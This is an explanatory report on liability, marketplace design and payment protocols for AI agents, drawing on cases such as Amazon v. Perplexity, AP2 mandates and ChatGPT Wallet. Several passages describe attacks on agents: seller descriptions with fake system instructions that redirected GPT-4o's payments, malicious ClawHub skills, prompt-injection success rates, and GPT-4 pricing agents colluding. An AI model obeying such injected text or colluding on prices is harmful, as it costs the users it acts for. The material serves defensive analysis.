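Joint and several liability gives X and Z a reason to ask whether Y is insured before they connect their agents to Y's. But a small company with a minor role may have to pay everyone's share. If both X and Y were bankrupt, Z would owe $90,000 despite being only 20% at fault. Some US states hold a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a minimum, often about half. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but only proportionally liable for harms such as pain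 and suffering. Large companies may also refuse to let small companies' agents join a shared project, because the small companies could not pay their share of a loss.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had injured him. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could show that he hadn't caused the injury. The same approach could help a supplier when two companies' agents carelessly sent harmful requests and the logs don't show whose request shut down its website. It would be harder to justify against 20 companies if only one agent did the damage, since each company probably didn't cause it.

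In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court took a different approach when many manufacturers had sold an identical drug. Each manufacturer had to pay according to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the drug that caused the injury. By analogy, a company that owned 60 of 100 identical agents might pay 60% of a loss. This is reasonable only if each agent posed about the same risk, which is doubtful when one company lets its agents use the whole internet and another restricts them to a few websites.

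Enterprise liability is the best rule when one organisation launches the agents or decides how they work together. The victim has an obvious party to claim from, and that party can limit the agents' access, watch the whole group and stop it. OpenAI's swarm fits this description even though OpenAI never meant the agents to cooperate. In the delivery case, the rule gives X a reason to demand logs and insurance from Y and Z before letting their agents in.

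It is unclear who this rule applies to when agents with different owners meet on their own. Suppose half of the agents on the message board had come from other companies. OpenAI would have hosted the board without knowing it existed, and none of the companies would have agreed to work together. A court could hold the host responsible if the host knew about the board or should have noticed it, but the host could shut down only the board and its own agents.

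Joint liability is easier to defend for owners who deliberately connected their agents, because they could have checked each other first. An owner whose agent joined a group of strangers could not have done this. If that owner was careless, proportional liability seems fairer. The owner's share should depend on the access they gave the agent and how quickly they acted on warnings, as well as how many messages the agent sent. Under this approach, a victim may go partly unpaid if some owners have no money.

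Owners who connect their agents on purpose can avoid much of this argument by agreeing beforehand on shares of responsibility, a method of investigation and minimum insurance. OpenAI's agents found one another within a day of the restart, and companies whose agents meet like this, without being deliberately connected, will have no such agreement.

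## Running a marketplace where agents trade

Agents with different owners that meet by chance have no agreement between them. A marketplace can supply one because its operator decides who takes part and on what terms. How much the operator should answer for depends on what it can see and control, which varies by type of marketplace.

An agent store offers agents, or add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Amazon's AWS Marketplace has listed agents for businesses since July 2025, and Salesforce runs a similar store called AgentExchange. ClawHub is a public library of add-ons for OpenClaw, a free personal agent. After a customer installs an agent or add-on, the store's operator may see little of what it does.

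In a trading venue, agents bargain for their principals, and the operator can often see every offer. In many working examples, only one side uses an agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes how Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Alibaba's Accio helps buyers negotiate with suppliers, and FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand market. The best-documented venues with agents on both sides are experiments.

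### Admitting an agent

Suppose an importer needs a safety manual translated into German, and its purchasing agent hires a translation agent through a marketplace for $500. The marketplace's operator should have verified who owns the translation agent. Otherwise, the importer may have only a username to identify whoever it has a claim against. The operator can check the owner's registration papers and confirm that the bank account is in the same name, but it can't easily tell whether a new company is a front for someone it expelled last year. It should therefore be held responsible for skipping the checks, but not for a forgery that a careful check would have missed.

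The next step is to check what the agent can do. The operator could have it translate a few sample pages and ask a German speaker to mark the translations. The result may no longer hold once the owner changes the model, so the operator should repeat the test after major updates. The operator should answer for any "verified translator" badge it displays, while the owner should answer for skills that the listing presents only as the owner's claim.

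The operator sets trading limits for each agent, such as $500 per job and $2,000 of unfinished work at any time. Because every trade passes through its software, the operator can enforce these limits exactly and should answer for any trade that exceeds them. But it can't know how much work an agent has accepted elsewhere.

### Reputation scores

Operators usually relax these limits as an agent's reputation improves. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, the public record of an agent's work, from trust, each customer's own judgement about a particular job. They describe three ways to build a reputation. A ledger can record the result of every job, other parties can sign credentials for specific skills, or the operator can score how the agent works, including whether it follows safety rules.

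An agent can easily game a ledger by doing easy jobs, as with the refund agent's small refunds. A perfect score on 200 one-page translations is little evidence of how well an agent would handle a safety manual, so the operator should show separate scores for each size and type of job.

An agent's owner could also buy good reviews by hiring the agent through fake customers. If the owner pays for 100 jobs at $10 each and the operator takes a 10% commission, the owner gets $900 back, so 100 perfect reviews cost $100. The operator can search its payment records for money that returns to its source, but it also earns a commission on every fake job. A competitor can damage the agent's reputation by hiring it for real jobs and falsely reporting that it failed.

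One person can manipulate reputation scores by creating many agents that appear unrelated, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The agents can review one another or replace one that the operator has expelled. The best defence is to attach the score to the verified owner, so that a new agent inherits its owner's record. Honest newcomers will still start with no record.

Reputation also works better when customers can tell what they received. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets with a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter on human participants. In that experiment, as in a garage, only the seller knew which service the customer needed. Adding reputation reduced the rate at which sellers provided too little from 73% to 64%. When customers could verify which service they had received, adding reputation reduced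 that rate from 53% to 36%.

The results for AI agents were less consistent. In four sets of simulations without that verification, adding reputation scores raised customers' average profit in two and lowered it in the other two. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a scoring system designed for human sellers will keep AI sellers honest.

### Escrow and bonds

With escrow, the operator holds the importer's $500 until the translation meets an agreed condition. This protects the importer if nothing arrives and the agent's owner if the importer refuses to pay. Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to decide whether the work is good enough. The customer can inspect it, an outside expert can audit it, the agent can supply a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or several agents can judge it and earn a reward for agreeing with the majority.

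None of these is ideal for the manual. The importer doesn't read German, and an expert costs money. A proof could show that the translation software ran on the right file, but not that the German is accurate. Judges built on the same model may all miss the same mistake. The operator should be accountable if it releases the money before the condition is met, but it can't guarantee the quality of every translation.

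A bond is money that the agent's owner deposits and loses if the agent cheats. Suppose the owner can gain $500 by delivering worthless text, and somebody notices 40% of the time. An owner who is caught forfeits both the $500 and the bond, B. The expected profit from cheating is

0.6 × $500 − 0.4 × B

which is zero when B is $750. The bond must therefore exceed $750 to make cheating unprofitable. In general, for a gain G and a probability p of getting caught,

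B > G × (1 − p) / p

| Chance of getting caught | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | $2,000 |
| 40% | $750 |
| 60% | $333 |
| 80% | $125 |

These figures assume the operator can take back the $500, which is easy while the money is in escrow. If the owner has already withdrawn it, the expected profit is $500 − 0.4 × B, and the bond must exceed $1,250.

One bond also can't cover many jobs at once. Suppose the owner posts a single $750 bond and cheats on ten $500 jobs, each with a separate 40% chance of discovery. The owner expects to keep $3,000 from the undiscovered jobs and is almost certain to lose the bond, for a profit of about $2,250. The operator should require a bond for each open job or limit the number of jobs.

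Large bonds also burden honest owners. A small firm may not have $750 to set aside for every $500 job. If the operator wrongly takes the bond on 2% of honest jobs, the expected cost is $15 per job. Improving checks is often better than requiring a larger bond, since raising the chance of discovery from 40% to 80% cuts the required bond by $625.

### Settling disputes and excluding offenders

Tomašev and colleagues propose counting the work as successful unless the customer challenges it within a fixed period. To challenge it, the customer must post a bond of the same size. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

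The matching bond discourages frivolous complaints, but it may also discourage valid ones. Suppose the importer must risk $750 to recover $500. If the chance of winning is q, a challenge is worthwhile only when

q × $500 > (1 − q) × $750

so the importer needs to be more than 60% sure of winning. An importer who can't read the translation may never be that sure. If customers drop good complaints, cheats are also caught less often, and the owner's bond has to be larger to deter them. A smaller bond for the customer, or a cheap first opinion from a translator, would make the system work better.

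Some errors appear only after the dispute period ends. If a mistranslated warning injures someone a year later, the escrow money will be gone. Tomašev and colleagues' scheme would still lower the agent's reputation, but the importer would have to make an ordinary legal claim against whichever party it hired. That party could then claim against its own subcontractors.

The operator should be accountable for whether both sides get a fair hearing, which it can know even if it can't tell who is right about the German. An outside panel is a better judge of serious disputes because the operator has a reason to favour a large seller whose commissions it wants to keep.

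When an agent is found to be malicious, Tomašev and colleagues recommend revoking its credentials, freezing its contracts and warning other participants. They also want market audits to distinguish an agent's own failures from harmful instructions that a customer gave it. The marketplace operator should exclude the agent's owner, who could otherwise launch a copy within minutes. The operator may have been unable to foresee the first fraud, but it has much less excuse if it lets the owner stay and a second customer loses money.

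### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

The operator of an agent store faces these choices before any trading begins, as ClawHub's operator did in early 2026. Koi Security examined 2,857 of ClawHub's add-ons, known as skills, and reported in February that 341 (about 12%) were malicious, including 335 from a single campaign. Many were presented as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and came with instructions to install another program first. On Apple computers, that program stole passwords and other private data.

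At the time, almost anyone could publish a skill using a GitHub account that was at least a week old. An operator can learn very little about who a publisher is from such an account. A bad skill is also more dangerous than an ordinary bad purchase because it may receive all the access the user has given the agent.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub began to hide any skill that more than three people had reported. Competitors can abuse this rule just as they can abuse reputation scores, since one with four accounts could hide a legitimate skill. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to examine every skill. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan finds malicious, puts warnings on suspicious ones and repeats the scans daily.

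Scanning is a sensible minimum, but OpenClaw acknowledged that it would not catch everything. A skill can do harm through plain English instructions that contain no recognisable malware. ClawHub's operator had set the rule that let strangers publish software without much checking, so it could hardly claim not to have known about that practice, though before the report it could fairly claim not to have known about particular skills.

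### Experiments with agents on both sides

An agent in a marketplace can do badly even when every participant is honest. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies how this happens, using a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, compared offers and paid. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

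Each customer wanted certain items and features, and a purchase had value only if it included all of them. The customer's gain from a purchase was

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the items. If a meal normally cost $12, an agent that found a suitable restaurant charging $11 gained $13 for its customer. If it paid $11 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the customer lost $11.

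When the software gave each agent the three best matches, customers' total gains came close to the maximum possible with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gains were lower when agents had to search for themselves, and longer lists of search results reduced them further. Going from three results to 100 reduced gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

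The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60–100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in their mildest case, where agents accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Even so, a restaurant in this market would gain more from a faster agent than from better food.

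Some businesses also tried to manipulate customers' agents through the businesses' own descriptions. They invented awards and reviews, warned of food poisoning at competitors, or inserted text that looked like a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all the payments to the dishonest business after reading the inserted instructions, and fake awards and reviews also worked on the two smaller models. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but customers who use cheap agents may still depend on similar models.

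Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real belongings for the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with a $100 budget, then bargained on Slack without human intervention. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that left an employee with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

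Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

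People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was balanced, compared with 4.05 for Opus users. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so users couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

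The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at one company, and nobody had much to gain from cheating. A commercial market would probably be harsher. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* supports the finding that some models negotiate much better than others. It puts weaker models in a separate group whose deals need an automatic profit check, while stronger models need only lighter monitoring.

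Neither Microsoft's experiment nor Anthropic's was designed to detect collusion. In a 2024 experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, GPT-4-based agents setting prices for competing firms settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. US law against price fixing generally requires an agreement between competitors, so agents that separately learn to keep prices high may not break it.

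### A bad bargain that broke no rule

The owner of the folding bike lost $27 by having Haiku sell it, but nobody lied or exceeded any authority. Contract law would not normally help the owner, because courts seldom ask whether a price was fair. The buyer shouldn't be held responsible for the loss, since the buyer's agent was supposed to get a good price.

In an ordinary market, the person who chose the agent should usually bear the loss, provided they knew what they were choosing. The seller could have prevented the $38 sale by setting a minimum price of $60. But Anthropic's participants didn't choose their model, didn't know which one they had and couldn't tell from the results. Anthropic assigned the models, so if it ran a real market this way, it should answer for the difference.

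An operator can also see information that users can't. It could tell the seller that similar bikes usually sell for $65, or that her agent gets 20% less than others for the same goods. If it has this information, profits from the trades and doesn't tell her, it shares responsibility for the bad bargain. A developer that advertises its agent as an expert negotiator should be accountable for that claim.

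The operator has even more control over the advantage of answering first. It could collect offers for 30 seconds and deliver them together in random order. It could also check whether a restaurant won the award mentioned in its description, and stop competing sellers from seeing one another's prices if those prices seem to be rising together. No individual buyer or seller can make these decisions about how the market works.

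Existing contract law already covers deals made by software, so Anthropic goes too far in writing that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". The law mainly lacks a duty to warn people that their agent is worse at bargaining than the other party's.

### When the law holds an operator liable

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, gives operators considerable protection by preventing courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), customers sued Apple after losing cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app from its App Store. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred their claims over how Apple had vetted and distributed the app, but not their claims over Apple's own statements about the store's safety, which failed for other reasons.

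ClawHub resembles the App Store in this respect, so if a malicious skill steals an American user's passwords, the user might have no claim against the operator. A "verified" badge is different because it is the operator's own statement. A false claim written by the operator's own sales agent is also different, though courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI-generated text.

Courts disagree about whether a marketplace is liable for defective physical goods that other companies sell through it. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for another company's defective laptop battery because Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result the next year in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* because Amazon had never owned the product.

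The reasoning in *Bolger* could extend to an operator that runs other companies' agents on its own computers, chooses which agent gets each job and collects the money. Such an operator has much more control than a site that only displays listings. The analogy is weaker for the translation agent, because *Bolger* concerned a dangerous object that burned someone. A court might class the agent as a service, and the importer's loss is purely financial.

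In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content as long as it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. An operator doesn't lose this protection by checking content voluntarily, so it has no legal reason to avoid doing so. After Koi Security published its findings, an operator covered by the Act would have had to remove the skills it knew were malicious.

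The protection has an exception for marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses. An operator can be liable under consumer law if it presents a product or service in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the operator provides it or controls whoever does. A marketplace that sells every agent's work under its own brand could easily fall under this exception. The exception would not help the importer, because the importer is a business.

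The Act also requires these consumer marketplaces to collect a business seller's name, address, identification and payment details, and to make reasonable efforts to check them. Small operators are exempt. The closest US equivalent, the INFORM Consumers Act, requires marketplaces to verify only high-volume sellers of physical consumer goods. A US store for agents may therefore have no comparable duty to find out who owns them, even though it is the only party that can.

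### When a site refuses the agent

A site may also refuse to deal with agents at all. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the agent to shop in its store. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) of using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's sites. Users had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had refused to let it into the store.

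In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that blocked Perplexity's agent and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on August 4.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) based the decision on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The federal anti-hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. It also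 worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) overstates the ruling in its headline summary, which is that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". The court considered only the federal law and its Californian equivalent, at a preliminary stage, and limited its decision to the evidence before it. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether, on other facts, it might control the Assistant enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. The result might differ for an agent that logs in from its developer's own computers.

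The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to its terms of service, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove this, the case may return to the question the court left open, because the ruling depended on what those servers do.

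The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. It told users that an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and says the agent can't see users' passwords or payment methods.

For now, a user's permission is enough to keep an agent like Comet's from breaking the anti-hacking law in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. But that permission doesn't oblige Amazon to serve the agent. Under the rule of attenuation, a user can't pass on authority she doesn't have, so if Amazon's terms forbid her to shop with an unapproved agent, she has no right to use one. The court decided who was entering Amazon's computers, not whether the user was entitled to use the Assistant there.

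Relying on those terms could put the blame on the wrong party. Amazon could close the shopper's account because she agreed to them, but Perplexity decided that the Assistant would not identify itself to Amazon, and she may not know that it doesn't. Perplexity is the better party to answer for that decision, and a law requiring developers to make their agents identify themselves would make it responsible.

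Requiring agents to identify themselves would also make it easier for Amazon to refuse competitors' agents. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity says the lawsuit is an attempt to suppress a rival that threatens Amazon's advertising. If identification were required, Amazon should have to publish its reasons for refusing an agent and apply the same conditions to its own.

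## Giving an agent the power to pay

An agent that a shop admits still needs a way to pay. If the user gives it her card number, anyone who tricks the agent or reads its logs could use the card until she notices. Payment companies and AI developers have therefore built several ways for an agent to make a particular payment without full access to the account. They differ most in whether the user approves each purchase and whether anyone can get the money back.

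### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose the user who wanted a conference ticket and got $300 of gift cards tries again. This time the tickets go on sale at 3 a.m., and she wants her agent to pay up to $300 for one while she sleeps. Her agent uses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

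The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate, each a digital document that somebody signs with a cryptographic key. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, which means it lists conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which means it covers one exact order. (Press coverage of the first version described separate intent, cart and payment mandates, as the documentation for FARIGATE, a program that checks agent payments, points out.)

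Before she goes to bed, she tells the agent what she wants, and the agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lets the agent buy one standard ticket from the official seller. The Payment Mandate lets it pay that seller up to $300 from one of her cards until 6 a.m. The agent passes both drafts to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software. AP2 bars language models from running this screen, since a manipulated model could show her one set of conditions and have her sign another. She approves the drafts with her fingerprint, and the software signs them. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

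At 3 a.m. the agent puts a ticket in its basket, and the seller returns an order for $250, signed with the seller's key. The agent creates and signs a closed version of each mandate, which includes a hash of the order to tie it to this item and price. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company (such as a digital wallet provider) that holds her card details. The credential provider checks the payment against her conditions and returns a payment token, a stand-in for the card number.

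The agent gives the seller this token and the two Checkout Mandates. The seller checks that the order hasn't changed and that she allowed this ticket, then asks its payment processor to charge the token. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and the card network passes the charge to her bank. The bank can approve it, decline it or ask her to confirm it, which would wake her up. If the bank approves, the processor and the seller sign receipts, and the banks settle the payment between them over the next few days.

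| Party | What it sees | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| User | The draft conditions | Whether they match what she asked for |
| Credential provider | Both Payment Mandates | Signatures, amount, payee, card and expiry |
| Seller | Both Checkout Mandates and the token | Signatures, the item, and that its own order is unchanged |
| Payment processor | The token and the Payment Mandates inside it | That the token belongs to this order |
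| User's bank | Amount, seller and token, and perhaps a flag that an agent is paying | Available funds and signs of fraud |

Her bank doesn't normally see what the agent bought. If the official seller also offered gift cards, a $300 gift card and a $300 ticket would look the same on her statement. Only the seller checks the items, so AP2 relies on the seller to refuse an order for the wrong thing, even though it would lose a sale. If the seller accepted the order anyway, the signed mandates would at least show that it should have refused.

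### What each mandate proves

According to the documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. What each mandate proves depends on who signed it.

| Mandate | Who signs | Main contents | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | The user, or the agent's provider for her | Allowed sellers, items and quantities, the agent's public key, expiry | Which orders she approved in advance |
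| Closed Checkout | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The seller's signed order and its hash | That the signer accepted this exact order |
| Open Payment | The user, or the agent's provider for her | Limits on the payment, the agent's public key, expiry | Which payments she approved in advance |
| Closed Payment | The user if present, otherwise the agent | Payee, amount, card and the hash of the order | That the signer authorised this payment for this order |

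AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of condition for an open mandate. The user can set a price range, a total budget, and how often the agent may pay. She can list the allowed payees, cards and payment services, restrict the payment to certain dates, and tie it to a particular Checkout Mandate. A seller or credential provider whose software doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as unmet, and can ask for the user's direct approval instead.

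In a complete example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user authorizes an agent to buy one pair of gold trainers from one seller for up to $200. The permission expires after an hour, and the agent finds the trainers for $199. The documentation defines the cap in cents, so this example writes $200 as 20000, but a shorter example writes a cap as 100.50. A program that read cents as dollars would turn a $200 limit into $20,000.

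A purchase described as signed by the user may have been signed in one of two ways. In the first, the user has a digital credential from an issuer the seller trusts, such as her bank, and signs with her own key. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs with its key after she approves. The company's signature proves only that the company vouches for her approval. If she later denies approving the purchase, the main evidence against her will come from the company, which may be liable if she is right.

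### Where the limits can fail

The user's $300 limit holds only if the agent can't use the same open mandate twice. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting a mandate again unless the recipient rejected the first attempt. But AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from taking over an agent, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker, so something other than the agent has to enforce this rule. The software that guards the agent's key should refuse to sign a second order. The credential provider may also refuse overlapping orders, but it doesn't have to. If neither refuses, two simultaneous orders could cost the user $600.

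The credential provider is the best party to track spending, because the agent doesn't control it. But if the user allows two cards held by different providers, each provider may see only its own payments, and a $1,000 monthly budget could become $2,000. Dakota, a payments company, describes a related problem in its own product. When each payee has a separate budget, adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend, even if nobody changes the existing budgets. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee.

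AP2 doesn't yet specify how one shopping agent can pass a mandate to another, so anyone who builds such a chain has to ensure separately that no agent passes on more authority than it received. It also leaves cancellation largely to the agent's provider, which should give users a way to manage their active mandates. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. A short expiry suits a ticket sale at 3 a.m. but not an instruction such as "buy these shoes when the price drops below $100", which might take months to complete.

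### Card networks and ChatGPT Wallet

The card networks have adapted a system they already use for phone payments, in which a token replaces the card number. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent its own token, so the bank can distinguish the agent's purchases from the cardholder's. A network or bank can block a token without cancelling the card. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to a shop, which helps the shop distinguish the agent from an unwanted bot.

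OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and launched it on November 13, 2026. It works with "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, and is initially open only to adults in the US who pay for ChatGPT Pro. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID. OpenAI records what the user allowed, and the card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

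According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), no earlier wallet combined hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. The check should work better here than in the experiments where people approved many excessive actions, because shoppers know roughly what a ticket costs and few buy enough in a day to tire of approving purchases. But an agent can't buy a ticket at 3 a.m. unless the shopper is awake to approve it.

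Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, instead of being asked about each one. A category limit controls the purpose of a purchase only crudely, because an agent allowed to spend on "travel" could still book the wrong flight.

A shop may still refuse an agent's payment. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that the wallet's tokens work with existing checkouts, but that the shops' fraud filters may reject them. Many retailers tuned these filters to stop automated buying and now have to let some of it through. OpenAI asks them to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. Some companies don't want agents at all. United Airlines, for example, said it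 would block them from booking tickets.

### Agents with their own wallets

Cards suit a $250 ticket better than a one-cent payment, which would cost more to process than it is worth. In 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol designed for small payments between programs. Its name comes from 402, the web's long-unused code for "Payment Required". Programs usually pay in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar.

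To buy a weather forecast from a paid service, an agent first sends an ordinary request. The service replies with code 402, a price, and its wallet address. The agent signs an authorisation to pay exactly that amount to that address within a short time, then repeats the request. The service, or a company acting for it, checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The agent then receives the forecast. It doesn't need an account with the service, and no bank takes part in the payment.

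Each authorisation is narrow, but nothing in the exchange limits how many the agent signs. An agent stuck in a loop that buys ten one-cent forecasts a second would spend $360 an hour. A cap on each payment wouldn't prevent this, so the wallet also needs a total budget. Who holds the wallet's key matters even more, because if the agent can read it, an attacker who takes over the agent can empty the wallet. A wallet service can instead hold the key and sign only payments within the owner's limits. AP2 has sample software that combines its mandates with x402, which would let the user's conditions apply to a stablecoin payment.

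| | AP2 with a card, user absent | Card-network token | ChatGPT Wallet | x402, agent's own wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Cap per payment, total budget | Bank or network can set a cap | User approves each total | Exact sum per payment, and the wallet's balance |
| Merchant | List of allowed sellers | Network can tie the token to one seller | User approves each order | One address per payment, no list unless the wallet adds one |
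| Time | Expiry and date window | Expiry date | Expiry date on the token | Short window for each payment |
| Purpose | Only as a list of items | None | User judges each purchase | None |
| Who can revoke | User, through the agent's provider, or her bank | User, bank or network | User, bank or network | Whoever controls the key, or the stablecoin's issuer by freezing the tokens |
| Reversal | Refund or card dispute | Refund or card dispute | Refund, or a dispute if eligible | Only if the recipient sends the money back |

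None of these methods is good at restricting an agent's spending to its intended purpose. An agent-held wallet gives the agent the most freedom, and its payments are the hardest to reverse, so it is best for small, frequent payments from a small balance. A user who pays for a $250 ticket in stablecoins gives up a good deal of protection for little benefit.

### Limiting the loss in advance

The brokerage app Robinhood lets customers authorize an agent to trade or use a credit card, and it assumes that the agent will sometimes go wrong. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes three controls: Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, the customer sets hard spending limits, and the customer can shut the agent off with one tap. The customer accepts the risk of whatever the agent orders.

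If a customer has $20,000 in savings and puts $500 in the agent's account, the agent can lose at most $500, provided it can't borrow or draw on the savings. This limit holds however the failure happens, so it is more dependable than any check on the agent's reasoning. Automatic top-ups would weaken it, because a customer who never checks an account that refills to $500 every week could lose $26,000 in a year. The off switch helps only once somebody notices a problem, but the separate balance limits losses even when nobody is watching.

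A small balance limits each customer's loss, but an attacker who reaches many agents can still steal a large total. In Suresh and Gao's tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time without AgentCap's protection and 5.1% of the time with it. At those rates, a malicious web page that reached 10,000 agents holding $300 each would earn the attacker about $1.37 million without the protection and $153,000 with it.

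When AgentCap was tested with GPT-5.4, none of the 949 attacks succeeded, but that result is statistically consistent with a true attack success rate of about 0.3%, which would mean a loss of roughly $9,500 across the same 10,000 agents. These figures show only the scale of the problem, because not all the tests involved payments and a real attacker would keep trying new wording.

Signed orders don't necessarily prevent fraud, because a real seller may be dishonest. The dishonest businesses that fooled GPT-4o in Microsoft's simulated market could have signed their orders like any other business. A list of allowed sellers would have stopped the payments, but only for customers who already knew which restaurants they wanted to use.

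### Why banks turned outside agents away

An agent that logs in to a bank with the customer's password doesn't need a mandate or a token, and may be able to reach all of the customer's money. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America said they would not let outside agents do this. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports their reasons. JPMorgan cited the risk of "rogue agents", possibly thousands, and said it would keep agents out until its own protective tools were ready. Citi said it was safeguarding customers' accounts and information. Bank of America wants to settle who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and thinks a person should approve money leaving an account.

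Customers can still let some approved services read their balances. The brokerage Charles Schwab announced a similar restriction the same week and was blocking Meta's assistant Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

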